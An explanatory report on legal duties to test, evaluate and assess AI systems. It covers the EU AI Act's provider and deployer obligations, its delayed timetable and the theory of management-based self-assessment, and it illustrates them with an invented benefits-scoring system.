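# Testing, evaluation and impact assessment as legal duties in AI governance

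## What these duties are and why laws use them

Many laws and official documents on artificial intelligence (AI) require someone to examine an AI system and record the result. The examiner may be the company that built the system, the organisation that uses it, an outside firm or a public authority. The examination can be a measurement on test data, a questionnaire about the people the system may hurt, or a check of documents against a list of legal requirements. Governments began to write these duties for AI in the late 2010s and borrowed most of their form from older laws on the environment, privacy and product safety.

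In this report, the provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. The assessor is whoever carries out a required check, and the check is a self-assessment when the assessor examines its own system or its own use of one.

### Five kinds of check

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs, or in chosen conditions, and measuring the result. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested eight setups of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 1,200 questions that members of parliament had asked British prime ministers. Each setup sorted the questions into 21 policy topics. The model's labels matched those of human coders on 68.2 to 70.3 per cent of the questions, depending on the setup.

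Deciding whether 70 per cent is good enough for a ministry to rely on requires evaluation, which is a judgement, based on tests and other evidence, of what a model or system can do and how safely it does it. A developer might give a new model a series of hacking tasks and conclude from the results whether the model is close to a level of skill that would make it dangerous to release. Such evaluation matters most for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into many different systems.

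An impact assessment is a documented forecast of how a particular use of AI may affect people, together with the measures planned in response. Canadian federal agencies make one by filling in a scored questionnaire, which includes a question on whether a decision's effects are reversible. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) distinguish risk assessment, which means looking ahead and deciding which harms to worry about, from evaluation, which means finding out whether the failures occur, how often and under which conditions. They argue that each is weak alone, because a forecast is only a declaration until it is tested, and the tests need a forecast to give them a standard.

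A conformity assessment is a check that a system meets its legal requirements, usually before anyone sells or uses it. The EU's AI Act requires one before anyone can sell a high-risk system. A high-risk system is one that a law places under stricter duties because of its purpose, such as ranking job applicants. The provider often does the check itself, but in some cases it must be done by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for this work.

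An audit is an examination of an existing system, usually by an outsider. The best-known example, the Gender Shades project, had no legal basis. The researcher Joy Buolamwini and colleagues tested facial analysis products from large technology companies and found them least accurate on the faces of darker-skinned women. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reports that a follow-up a year later found significantly less bias in the audited products than in comparable products that had not been audited. Some laws now require a narrower kind of audit, the bias audit, in which an independent auditor calculates whether a tool selects or scores demographic groups at different rates.

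One duty can contain several of these. An impact assessment may call for tests, and a conformity assessment usually rests on them.

### The seven parts of a duty

A duty's name is therefore a poor guide to what it requires. Metcalf and colleagues start from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who breaks accountability into five elements: an actor who gives an account, a forum that judges it, the relationship between the two, the criteria for the account, and the consequences. For legal duties on AI, it helps to add what triggers the duty, what the assessor examines, and when. A duty can then be described in seven parts: trigger, object, assessor, timing, method or pass mark, recipient, and consequence.

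For example, a city might want to buy a system that scores applications for welfare benefits. A software company is the provider, and the city's benefits office is the deployer. Caseworkers will see each applicant's score and look more closely at applicants with low scores. A fairly demanding duty on the city could look like this.

| Part | Meaning | In the city's case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or feature that brings the duty into play | The office plans to acquire a system that affects who receives benefits |
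| Object | The thing under examination | The scoring system, together with the way caseworkers will use the scores |
| Assessor | Whoever does the work | The benefits office, with test results from the provider |
| Timing | When, and how often | Before the city signs the contract, and again after any major change |
| Method or pass mark | How the assessor examines the system, and the measured result that counts as a pass | A trial on past applications; the system may give a wrongly low score to at most 5 in 100 eligible applicants in any group |
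| Recipient | Whoever sees the result | The city council and the public, who can comment before the purchase |
| Consequence | What follows from a bad result | No contract until the provider has corrected the fault |

The figure of 5 in 100 is an illustration, and many real duties set no pass mark. Without one, the office would report the error rate it found and decide for itself whether that rate was acceptable.

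Small changes in the wording of a duty make a large difference. If the duty covers only the software, nobody has to check whether overworked caseworkers will refuse everyone with a low score. If the benefits office can file a bad result without acting on it, applicants may be no better off, even if the testing is identical. A duty triggered only by purchases misses systems that an agency gets for free. The data company Palantir, for example, gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police without charge, which made it less visible to the city council. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) cites that case as a reason to cover every system, however an agency acquires it.

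### Law, guidance and standards

The same seven parts can appear in a statute, a regulator's advice or a standards body's document, but an assessor who ignores them faces very different risks in each case.

An authority or a court can enforce a duty in binding law with a fine, an order or a ban on sale. Official guidance carries no penalty of its own. It sets out how a public body reads the law or what it regards as good practice, and an organisation that departs from it may have to defend its choice. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes both layers in American seafood regulation. A binding rule requires fish processors to write a plan for controlling hazards. A guide from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes plans that the agency would probably accept, and a processor that prefers other controls must show scientifically that they are adequate.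 One risk is that firms come to treat the guide as law and lose the freedom the law gave them to choose other controls.

Voluntary standards, such as ISO 14001 for environmental management and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, bind only those who adopt them. The AI framework calls for documented test sets and metrics. A voluntary standard can still acquire legal weight. In the EU, a harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A buyer can also write a standard into a contract. If a city did this with a standard that calls for tests, its software company would owe the city those tests under the contract, even if no law required them.

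### From environmental statements to algorithms

Impact assessment began in environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since the start of 1970, requires federal agencies to examine how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to report the effects in an environmental impact statement. Congress had public agencies in mind, but courts applied the act to any project that needs federal money or a federal permit. As Selbst (2021) points out in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, private companies have therefore been doing impact assessments for as long as governments have.

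Impact assessment is based on comparing what would happen if a project went ahead with what would happen if it did not. To assess a new factory's effect on a river, for example, the assessor estimates the level of pollutants with and without the factory. Since nobody can observe both, Metcalf and colleagues call this "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor".

Impact assessments then spread from environmental law to human rights, policing, sentencing and privacy, and changed along the way. Environmental law separates the developer who proposes a project from the agency that judges it. US privacy impact assessments drop that separation, so an agency studies its own handling of personal data and then declares the study adequate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, partly restored the separation. An organisation that finds a high risk in its data protection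 impact assessment must consult the national data protection authority, though the public does not see the assessment.

Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed algorithmic impact assessments in 2018 to bring the public back into decisions about public agencies' automated systems. The process starts before an agency commits itself to a system. The agency first publishes its definition of an automated decision system, so that people can see what the rules cover. It then discloses the purpose, reach and timetable of each system it has or wants. Next, it assesses possible errors, bias and harm to the communities affected, identifies ways to address them, and then plans how to give outside researchers access once the system is running. The public comments on all of this. People who consider the assessment inadequate, or the use of the system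 harmful, can challenge the agency through a formal procedure. The agency must also renew the assessment over time.

For the welfare system, these steps would mean arguing about wrongly refused applicants before the city signs the contract, when it can still withdraw. Reisman and colleagues made modest claims for the idea, conceding that environmental statements had by no means solved environmental degradation but crediting them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public.

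Later designs kept the name but changed the requirements. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in the US Congress, would have applied the duty to private companies above a certain size and covered both new systems and those already in use. It would have let each company decide whether to share the results with anyone outside.

### Why a state would let firms check themselves

These laws leave the examination to the organisation with the most to lose from a bad result. The main justification for this comes from a theory of regulation that developed separately from impact assessment, although Coglianese and Nash (2006) compare its methods to the planning duties that the environmental act put on government agencies.

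Coglianese and Lazer distinguish rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. Technology-based rules prescribe what a firm must do or install. Performance-based rules set a required result and let the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules apply earlier, at the planning stage. They require the firm to study what could go wrong and write a plan to prevent it, and most also require it to carry out the plan and keep records. For welfare scoring, a technology-based rule might prescribe a particular kind of statistical model, and a performance-based rule might cap the rate of wrongful refusals. A management-based rule would require the firm to find out how its system could harm applicants and show what it has done to address those risks.

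The main example is food safety. Inspectors in US meat plants used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Since the late 1990s, processors have had to map each step of production, identify the points at which they can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record what they do when a reading goes over the limit. The government lets each firm choose its points and limits because the firm knows its own machines, staff and suppliers and can adapt faster when conditions change.

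The theoretical case for management-based regulation is strongest where results are hard to measure and firms differ from one another or change quickly. If the authority can measure results at low cost, a performance rule is usually better, and if firms are alike and their technology is stable, a technology rule will do. Management-based regulation also works only if the authority can detect and penalize bad planning or inaction.

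A small model shows why. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the gain or loss to the firm from carrying out what the plan recommends. The firm learns *M* only after planning, so it decides whether to plan based on the expected value, *E(M)*. Without penalties, it plans if *E(M)* > *C* and acts on the plan if *M* > 0. The state can change both choices by imposing an expected penalty *P₁* for not planning and *P₂* for planning but not acting. The firm then plans if *E(M)* − *C* > −*P₁* and acts if *M* > −*P₂*.

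A duty to act on what an assessment finds can discourage firms from doing the assessment, unless the law also penalises them for not doing it. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a one-in-ten chance that a study will uncover a change worth $1 million to it. The study's expected value to the firm is $100,000, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that the study uncovers a fix that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not do the study.

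Sometimes requiring companies to plan is enough to get them to act. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to study how they could use less, without requiring them to act on the study, and about 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer think that more often neither planning nor acting pays for itself, so the state has to enforce both. This is probably true of the company selling the welfare system, because a thorough study of wrongful refusals costs money and the people refused are not its customers.

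The early record from food safety was mixed. In 2000 and 2001 the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, in 42 of them because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan and lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Still, *Salmonella* in the meat the department sampled fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, so they are only weak evidence for the theory.

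*Regulatory Markets* (2023) reports that nearly all AI regulation in Western countries, mandatory or voluntary, follows this management-based model. El Filali and Bedar likewise find that the EU's AI Act, the US framework and FDA guidance all call for evaluation but leave the method largely to those who carry it out. Yorke, who applies the theory to AI in public services, argues that such discretion is not in itself a failure, since knowledge of the task can be a good reason to delegate.

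AI seems to meet the condition about variety easily. A benefits scorer, a chatbot and a tool for reading X-rays have little in common, and they all change from year to year. AI meets the condition about measurement only in part. The city could count how often the scores disagree with its caseworkers, but it would struggle to count the eligible people who gave up after a refusal. Whether authorities have the staff and powers to judge an assessment will vary by country and regulator.

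### The case against

Selbst accepts much of this reasoning. He says impact assessment should make developers think about harm while changes are still easy to make, and leave a record of their decisions that the public and future lawmakers can learn from. He considers it most useful when effects are unknown and hard to measure, the people able to estimate them have too little reason to do so, and the public has no other way to get the information, a description that fits algorithms well.

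His doubt concerns what happens inside a company. Because the law has to rely on the firm's knowledge, the firm influences what the law comes to mean in practice. Managers who want to avoid liability and protect profit will shape the exercise accordingly, and he expects this to undermine the first aim, at least in the short term. The second aim is less vulnerable, because regulators can learn something even from partial records. He does not see hiring independent assessors as an easy solution, because they depend for their income on the industry they assess. Coglianese and Lazer raise the same worry about private inspectors, who have a reason to keep their clients satisfied.

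Metcalf and colleagues go further and question what impact assessments measure. A harm is something that happens to people, such as a family losing its benefits and then its flat. An "impact" is a category that institutions have agreed to measure, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups. It is a proxy for the harm and can be a poor one. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, uses an algorithm to help screeners decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. Both outcomes reflect how people and agencies respond to families rather than whether abuse occurred, so a model built on them can repeat any bias in those responses.

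It matters a great deal who defines the impacts. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a human rights impact assessment of its role in Myanmar, where critics said its platform had played a key part in a conflict that drove some 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants followed the accepted method and listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants' report left out the refugee crisis. Under pressure from the public and the report, Facebook removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military, but it decided for itself which findings to act on. When a company is both the actor being assessed and the forum that judges it, it can gradually settle what compliance means, a process that the legal scholars Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh call legal endogeneity.

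Yorke's experiment shows how much the choice of method can change a result, even without bad faith. One setup had an accuracy of 69.6 per cent. Counting only the questions on which all eight setups agreed raised the figure to 79.0 per cent, although no labels had changed. A provider free to choose its measure could report either figure.

Metcalf and colleagues would keep assessment, but they want an outside body with the power to demand changes, and they want the people affected to help decide what counts as an impact. Even then, nobody can be certain that an assessment has covered every harm, because the usual way to discover the harms is another assessment. They call this problem the assessor's regress, and think that only agreement within a legitimate forum can end it.

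### What each side predicts

If Coglianese and Lazer are right, assessments will reveal faults that an authority would not have found by itself, and firms will correct some of them before release. The effect should depend on enforcement. Firms should do assessments more often and better if an authority reads them, has staff who can judge them and punishes poor ones. Many firms will treat them as a formality if nobody checks.

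Selbst's argument implies that assessments will change few designs in the early years, but that the documents will still be useful, and more so as industry habits change. Metcalf and colleagues' argument implies that organizations that assess themselves will mostly clear themselves. They will measure what they already have metrics for, mainly differences between legally protected groups, and miss harms that the people affected could have identified immediately.

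All of them expect little from a duty that no outsider enforces, so evidence that firms neglect such duties does not show which of them is right. Evidence from enforced duties is more useful. If inspectors examine the city's assessment, the software company meets every requirement, and wrongful refusals fall, that would support Coglianese and Lazer. If the company meets every requirement but families still lose benefits in ways the assessment never counted, the measure is at fault, and stricter inspection against it would not help those families.

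## Testing duties on the makers of high-risk systems

If the city that wants to score benefit applications were in the EU, the AI Act's duties for providers of high-risk systems would apply to its software company. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists certain uses of AI in access to essential public services as high-risk. It also uses applying for a public benefit as an example of when it can be hard to find out whether a system has treated someone unfairly.

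The duties apply from a system's first design until long after its sale, but companies do not have to meet them yet. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law, moved the start date for systems like this one from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

A provider can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so falls outside the high-risk rules. It must then document its reasons before the sale and enter the system in an EU database. The company would struggle to argue that a score that decides which applicants face extra scrutiny poses no significant risk.

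### Risk management and testing

The first duty is risk management. Under *Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate those risks for both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and add any risks found after the sale. It should remove or reduce risks through design where technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training.

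For the benefits scorer, the obvious risk is that an eligible person gets a low score and loses support. A foreseeable misuse is that caseworkers refuse everyone with a low score without reading the file. The company could respond by showing caseworkers the reasons for a score before the score itself. It would not have to solve the city's shortage of caseworkers, because Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A separate duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment, covers the city's own use of the system.

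The provider must test the system before selling it, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Setting these first prevents the provider from guaranteeing a pass by choosing its threshold after seeing the results.

An invented example shows how this might work. Suppose the company picks as its metric the share of eligible applicants who get a wrongly low score. It decides that the system passes if the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below 5 per cent. If *p* is the share observed in a test on *n* eligible people, a simple approximation puts the upper limit for the true share at

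*p* + 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The company tests the system on past applications from 1,100 eligible people, of whom 100 speak a minority language.

| Group | Eligible people tested | Wrongly low scores | Observed share | Upper limit | Below 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority language | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | 3.9% | Yes |
| Minority language | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 5.8% | No |
| Everyone together | 1,100 | 33 | 3.0% | 3.8% | Yes |

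The system's observed error rate is the same in both groups, but 100 people are too few to rule out a true rate above 5 per cent. If the company applies its threshold to each group separately, the system fails, and the company needs about 200 people from the smaller group to show that a 3 per cent error rate meets the threshold. The system would have passed on the same data if the company had decided beforehand to count everyone together.

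Either company would have set a metric and a threshold in advance. An authority could object that a combined rate is not appropriate for a benefits system, but Article 9 lists no metrics and sets no maximum error rate to support the objection. The provider also chooses the level of confidence and the groups to compare.

A less visible choice is how to establish who was eligible. The easiest way is to treat the caseworkers' past decisions as correct. Anyone they wrongly refused then counts as ineligible, and a low score for that person counts as a success. The test would therefore miss the mistakes that the system learned from the caseworkers.

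Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after the measures and tests "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes that judgement, but for most systems it will be the provider.

### Data, accuracy and security

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting in which the deployer will use the system. A model trained on applications from a capital city might misjudge applicants from a farming town where incomes vary by season.

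The provider must examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. In benefits scoring, for example, a low score may lead to a refusal, which enters the city's records, and the next version of the model learns from those records that similar people are not eligible.

A provider needs data on ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. Article 4a, which the amending law added, lets a provider use it when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once the bias is corrected. The city may use sensitive data in the same way, although Article 4a does not oblige it to look for bias.

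The AI Act defines test data as data used for an independent evaluation of a system before it goes on sale, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act. The definition does not require an outside evaluator, so a provider can set aside part of its data and run the test itself.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. A robust system copes with errors and inconsistencies, such as a form with half its fields missing. Cybersecurity includes protection against attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. For example, someone who found a phrase that always raised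 an application's score could sell it to applicants.

Article 15 sets no figures either, but it requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The city can check the declared figure against its own records, though the company could declare only the combined error rate and omit the separate rate for the smaller group.

The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for these requirements. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) describe a gap between the Act's legal terms and machine learning research, and offer their analysis to the people writing standards and benchmarks. An engineer who has measured robustness by an accepted method may still not know whether a lawyer would call the result appropriate.

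### Quality management

Articles 9, 10 and 15 concern the system, while Article 17 requires the company to have written procedures for its work on high-risk AI. These must cover how and how often the company will examine and test a system before, during and after development, as well as data management, record-keeping and staff responsibilities. El Filali and Bedar read Article 17 as implicitly requiring repeatable evaluation.

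Under the amended Article 17, a company can scale this system to its size, as long as it stays rigorous enough for its products to comply. Small and medium-sized firms may follow parts of it in a simplified form, and the Commission must write guidelines on which parts. The benefits company might therefore need fewer documents than a multinational, but it could not use its size to justify a higher rate of wrongful refusals.

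### Who carries out the conformity assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone must confirm that it meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* divides high-risk systems by their use. The amending law rewrote the part on regulated products.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Most high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education, credit and public benefits | The provider |
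| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems without such standards, or whose provider has applied them only in part | A notified body |
| AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The Commission can also issue common specifications where standards are missing. A biometrics provider that applies them has the same choice as one that follows harmonised standards. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

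The benefits company may therefore assess its own system, through a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality management against Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the requirements for the system, and confirms that its development work and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration that the system complies. The company must keep the documentation ready for the authorities, but no outsider has to read it before the system is sold.

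A notified body would examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. It could, for instance, ask the company why it had combined the two language groups.

Makers of AI-equipped medical devices usually face outside checks already, and the amended Article 43 adds the AI requirements to those checks. Where a product law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

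### After the sale

A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider described in its original assessment, including those that result from the system learning in use, do not count as substantial, so a provider can avoid later assessments by predicting how its system will change.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system once customers are using it. According to Osborne Clarke, this means collecting and reviewing experience from use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The provider then uses what it learns in its risk management under Article 9. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

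The benefits company could count how many refused applicants win on appeal, if the city shares the figures. The company would learn much less about those who never appeal. The Commission had planned a binding template for monitoring plans, but the amending law replaced it with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

If the authorities find that a system does not comply with the rules, they can order the provider to correct it or take it off the market. Providers that breach their duties can also be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

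### The case for and against self-assessment

One argument for letting companies assess themselves is that a company knows its system better than an outside assessor would. Coglianese and Lazer made the same argument about food plants. Self-assessment also spares the company the fee and delay of an outside assessment.

Europe is short of assessors, too. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists delays in designating assessment bodies among the problems raised in the Commission's public consultation. As a stopgap, the amending law lets bodies that already check products such as medical devices assess the AI in them for 18 months while they apply for designation under the Act, if they meet certain conditions. It also introduces codes for the types of AI each body is designated to assess, with separate entries for text, images, generative AI and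 newer technologies such as AI agents. Few bodies are likely to be competent in all of them. If every hiring tool and benefits scorer also needed an outside assessment, the queue could be long.

However, the benefits company chooses the metric and the threshold, selects the test data, runs the test, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and signs the result. It loses money if it decides the risk is unacceptable. Metcalf and colleagues' objection to an actor that serves as its own forum applies almost exactly, at least until an authority reviews the file.

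Using a notified body would not completely remove the conflict of interest, because the provider may choose any notified body and pays for the work. The law also sets no error rate for the body to apply, so it would have to decide for itself what is appropriate. An outside check would make it harder for the provider to hide a bad result by choosing a convenient metric, but it would work much better with a detailed standard.

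Under the Act, the Commission may later extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III, including public benefits, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to carry it out.

### The missing standards

Lawmakers left the figures out of the Act partly because they expected engineers to supply the detail. The European Commission asks two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write European standards, which a joint committee drafts. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal. A company that does not follow a cited standard gets no presumption of compliance and has to show by other means that it meets the law.

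The work has gone slowly. The Commission's request of May 2023 set a deadline of April 2025, which the Commission extended after the two organisations missed it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new date as August 2025, while a timeline from the Council of the EU puts it a year later. Most of the standards were not ready by either date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures that the two organisations agreed on in October 2025. They included asking the committee to set up a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the end of 2026.

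EN 18286, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act and the only one that was ready in time. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that the others were still in development that month. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as the planned publication date for the draft cybersecurity standard.

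The new standard EN 18286 gives the benefits company a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, and so a clearer way to comply with Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", but it changes only one part of the company's work. It does not settle whether 5 per cent is an acceptable share of wrongful low scores, because that question falls under Articles 9 and 15. It also does not let a biometrics provider avoid a notified body, because that choice depends on standards for the system's own requirements, such as data and accuracy.

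Any thresholds in the remaining standards could become the normal measure of compliance across Europe, so it matters who writes them. The European Ombudsman has taken up a complaint about the transparency rules for the two organisations and the range of experts on the committee. According to the Council of the EU, the organisations have set up a task group to bring in more kinds of participants. Campaigners and people who have lost benefits may still find it hard to take part in years of technical meetings. Selbst expects companies to influence what a rule means, and if these groups are absent, companies could do so through the standard as well as through their own assessments.

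### The delay and the objections to it

Under the amending law, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Most of the Act no longer applies to machinery, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave two main reasons for the delay: standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without good reason. The Commission had first proposed to start the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other aids were ready, with the two dates as final limits. Telecoms groups wanted a full year after the standards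 were ready. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for fixed dates, and the final law has them, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

According to Niestadt, civil society groups and trade unions urged the Commission to stop any attempt to reopen the Act, and the European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. The Commission prepared no separate impact assessment for its proposal, arguing that the changes were technical. Niestadt notes that the Commission's own rules call for one whenever it can choose between policy options, and that some stakeholders rejected the argument. The delay is a substantive change for people whose applications a system scores during the sixteen additional months without the required tests.

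If a company sells one copy of a system before the new duties begin on 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same version without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A bank could therefore use an unchanged credit scorer indefinitely without the required tests. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design is unchanged, so a benefits scorer could go without those tests for up to 32 months after the duties begin.

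The official text gives the 2030 deadline in its paragraph on systems already on the market. The more natural reading is that a new scorer first sold in 2028 must comply before the sale. The law firm Cooley, however, presents 2030 as a special deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities in general. The difference matters to a city about to buy a scorer, which could ask the company when it sold its first copy.

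### What compliance costs

When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated the maximum cost of compliance and paperwork for companies at €10,000. In a later document, Commission staff acknowledged that several of the original cost estimates could be too low. Niestadt, who reports both documents, also cites the Commission's estimate that its proposed change to the timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million. The full set of proposed amendments would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, more than half of it from relaxing a duty to train staff in AI.

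€10,000 may be too little for a thorough test. Suppose the benefits company does not trust the old decisions and pays experienced caseworkers to re-examine the files of the 1,100 eligible people in its test. If each file takes an hour and caseworkers cost €40 an hour, the review costs roughly €44,000. The company would save most of that by accepting the old decisions as correct, but it would miss the mistakes in them. Estimates of the Act's costs therefore depend on the assumed quality of the test, and the Act does not specify how good the test must be.

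None of these figures includes the cost of wrongful refusals to the people refused. The savings from the delay go to businesses, and the Commission could not have compared them with the harm that earlier testing might have prevented without an impact assessment, which it did not make.

### Voluntary frameworks

A company selling the same scorer in the United States faces no comprehensive federal AI law. Federal policy relies more on standards, especially the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* named the framework among the most notable voluntary ones in 2022, while NIST was still writing it.

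The framework treats test, evaluation, verification and validation as work that continues throughout a system's life. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does its job in the conditions where people will use it. If the benefits company has promised to give wrongly low scores to fewer than 5 per cent of eligible applicants, it can verify that by testing the system on past applications. To validate the system, the company would also have to check whether eligible people still get their money when busy caseworkers use the scores.

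NIST also asks organisations to involve independent assessors or in-house experts who did not build the system. This goes further than internal control under the AI Act, which allows the people who build a system to assess it themselves. But as El Filali and Bedar point out, NIST does not define how much evaluation is enough.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, resembles Article 17 more closely. It describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. The organisation sets a policy, assesses its AI risks and the possible effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what it finds. An outside certification body can then examine and certify the management system.

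The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not how well a particular product performs. The organisation also decides how much risk it will accept, so a certified company could still sell a scorer that wrongly gives one in ten eligible applicants a low score. In the EU, the certificate brings no presumption of compliance. Under any of these arrangements, a city that wants a firm limit on wrongful refusals has to write the metric and the threshold into its contract.

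## Impact assessment duties on organisations that use AI

When a city buys software that scores applications, the contract can require the software company to meet a maximum error rate. But the city still decides how its caseworkers use the scores, how many files each of them handles in a day, and what a refused applicant can do about a mistake. A system that passes every test can still cause harm in an office that is short of staff. Several governments therefore require organisations that use AI to do their own impact assessments, though they disagree about which organisations must do them and what should follow from a bad result.

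### Who must assess fundamental rights in the EU

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. Fundamental rights here are those in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, equal treatment and access to social assistance. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, together with the provider's duties.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* states that the duty covers public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, when they use almost any of the high-risk systems in Annex III. The exception, according to the law firm Freshfields, is safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the water supply. A separate rule covers any deployer, such as a bank or insurer, that uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risk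 and set prices for life and health insurance.

The city must assess its benefits scorer because it is a public body, but the duty does not cover ordinary employers. If a supermarket chain uses AI to rank job applicants' CVs, the system is high-risk, so its provider must test it, and the chain must follow the instructions for use and assign someone to oversee it. The chain does not have to assess how the ranking may affect applicants' rights, but the city would have to if it used the same system to hire caseworkers. A wrongly rejected applicant misses out on a job in both cases, so the type of organisation is a poor guide to the size of the harm.

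It is harder to tell which private firms count as providing public services. A recital (an explanatory passage in the law) lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where they may do so. A private clinic that treats publicly insured patients is probably covered, but a landlord who lets flats at market rents probably is not, even though housing is on the list.

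### What the assessment contains

Article 27 lists six contents. The city's answers below are invented.

| Required content | What the city might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | Caseworkers read the application, then see the score, and give low-scoring files a second check |
| How long and how often it will use the system | For two years, on about 400 new applications a week |
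| The people and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, particularly speakers of minority languages and people with irregular incomes |
| The specific risks of harm to them, in light of the provider's information | Eligible people lose support; the provider tested the system on only 100 speakers of a minority language |
| How human oversight will work, following the instructions for use | Any caseworker can overrule a score, and a supervisor rereads a sample of refusals each month |
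| What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | The city stops using scores for any group with an unusual number of successful appeals, and pays arrears |

The city needs the provider's help to describe the risks. If the provider has declared only a combined error rate, the city may not know that the test on the smaller group was inconclusive. The city could run its own test on past applications, but Article 27 does not require it to.

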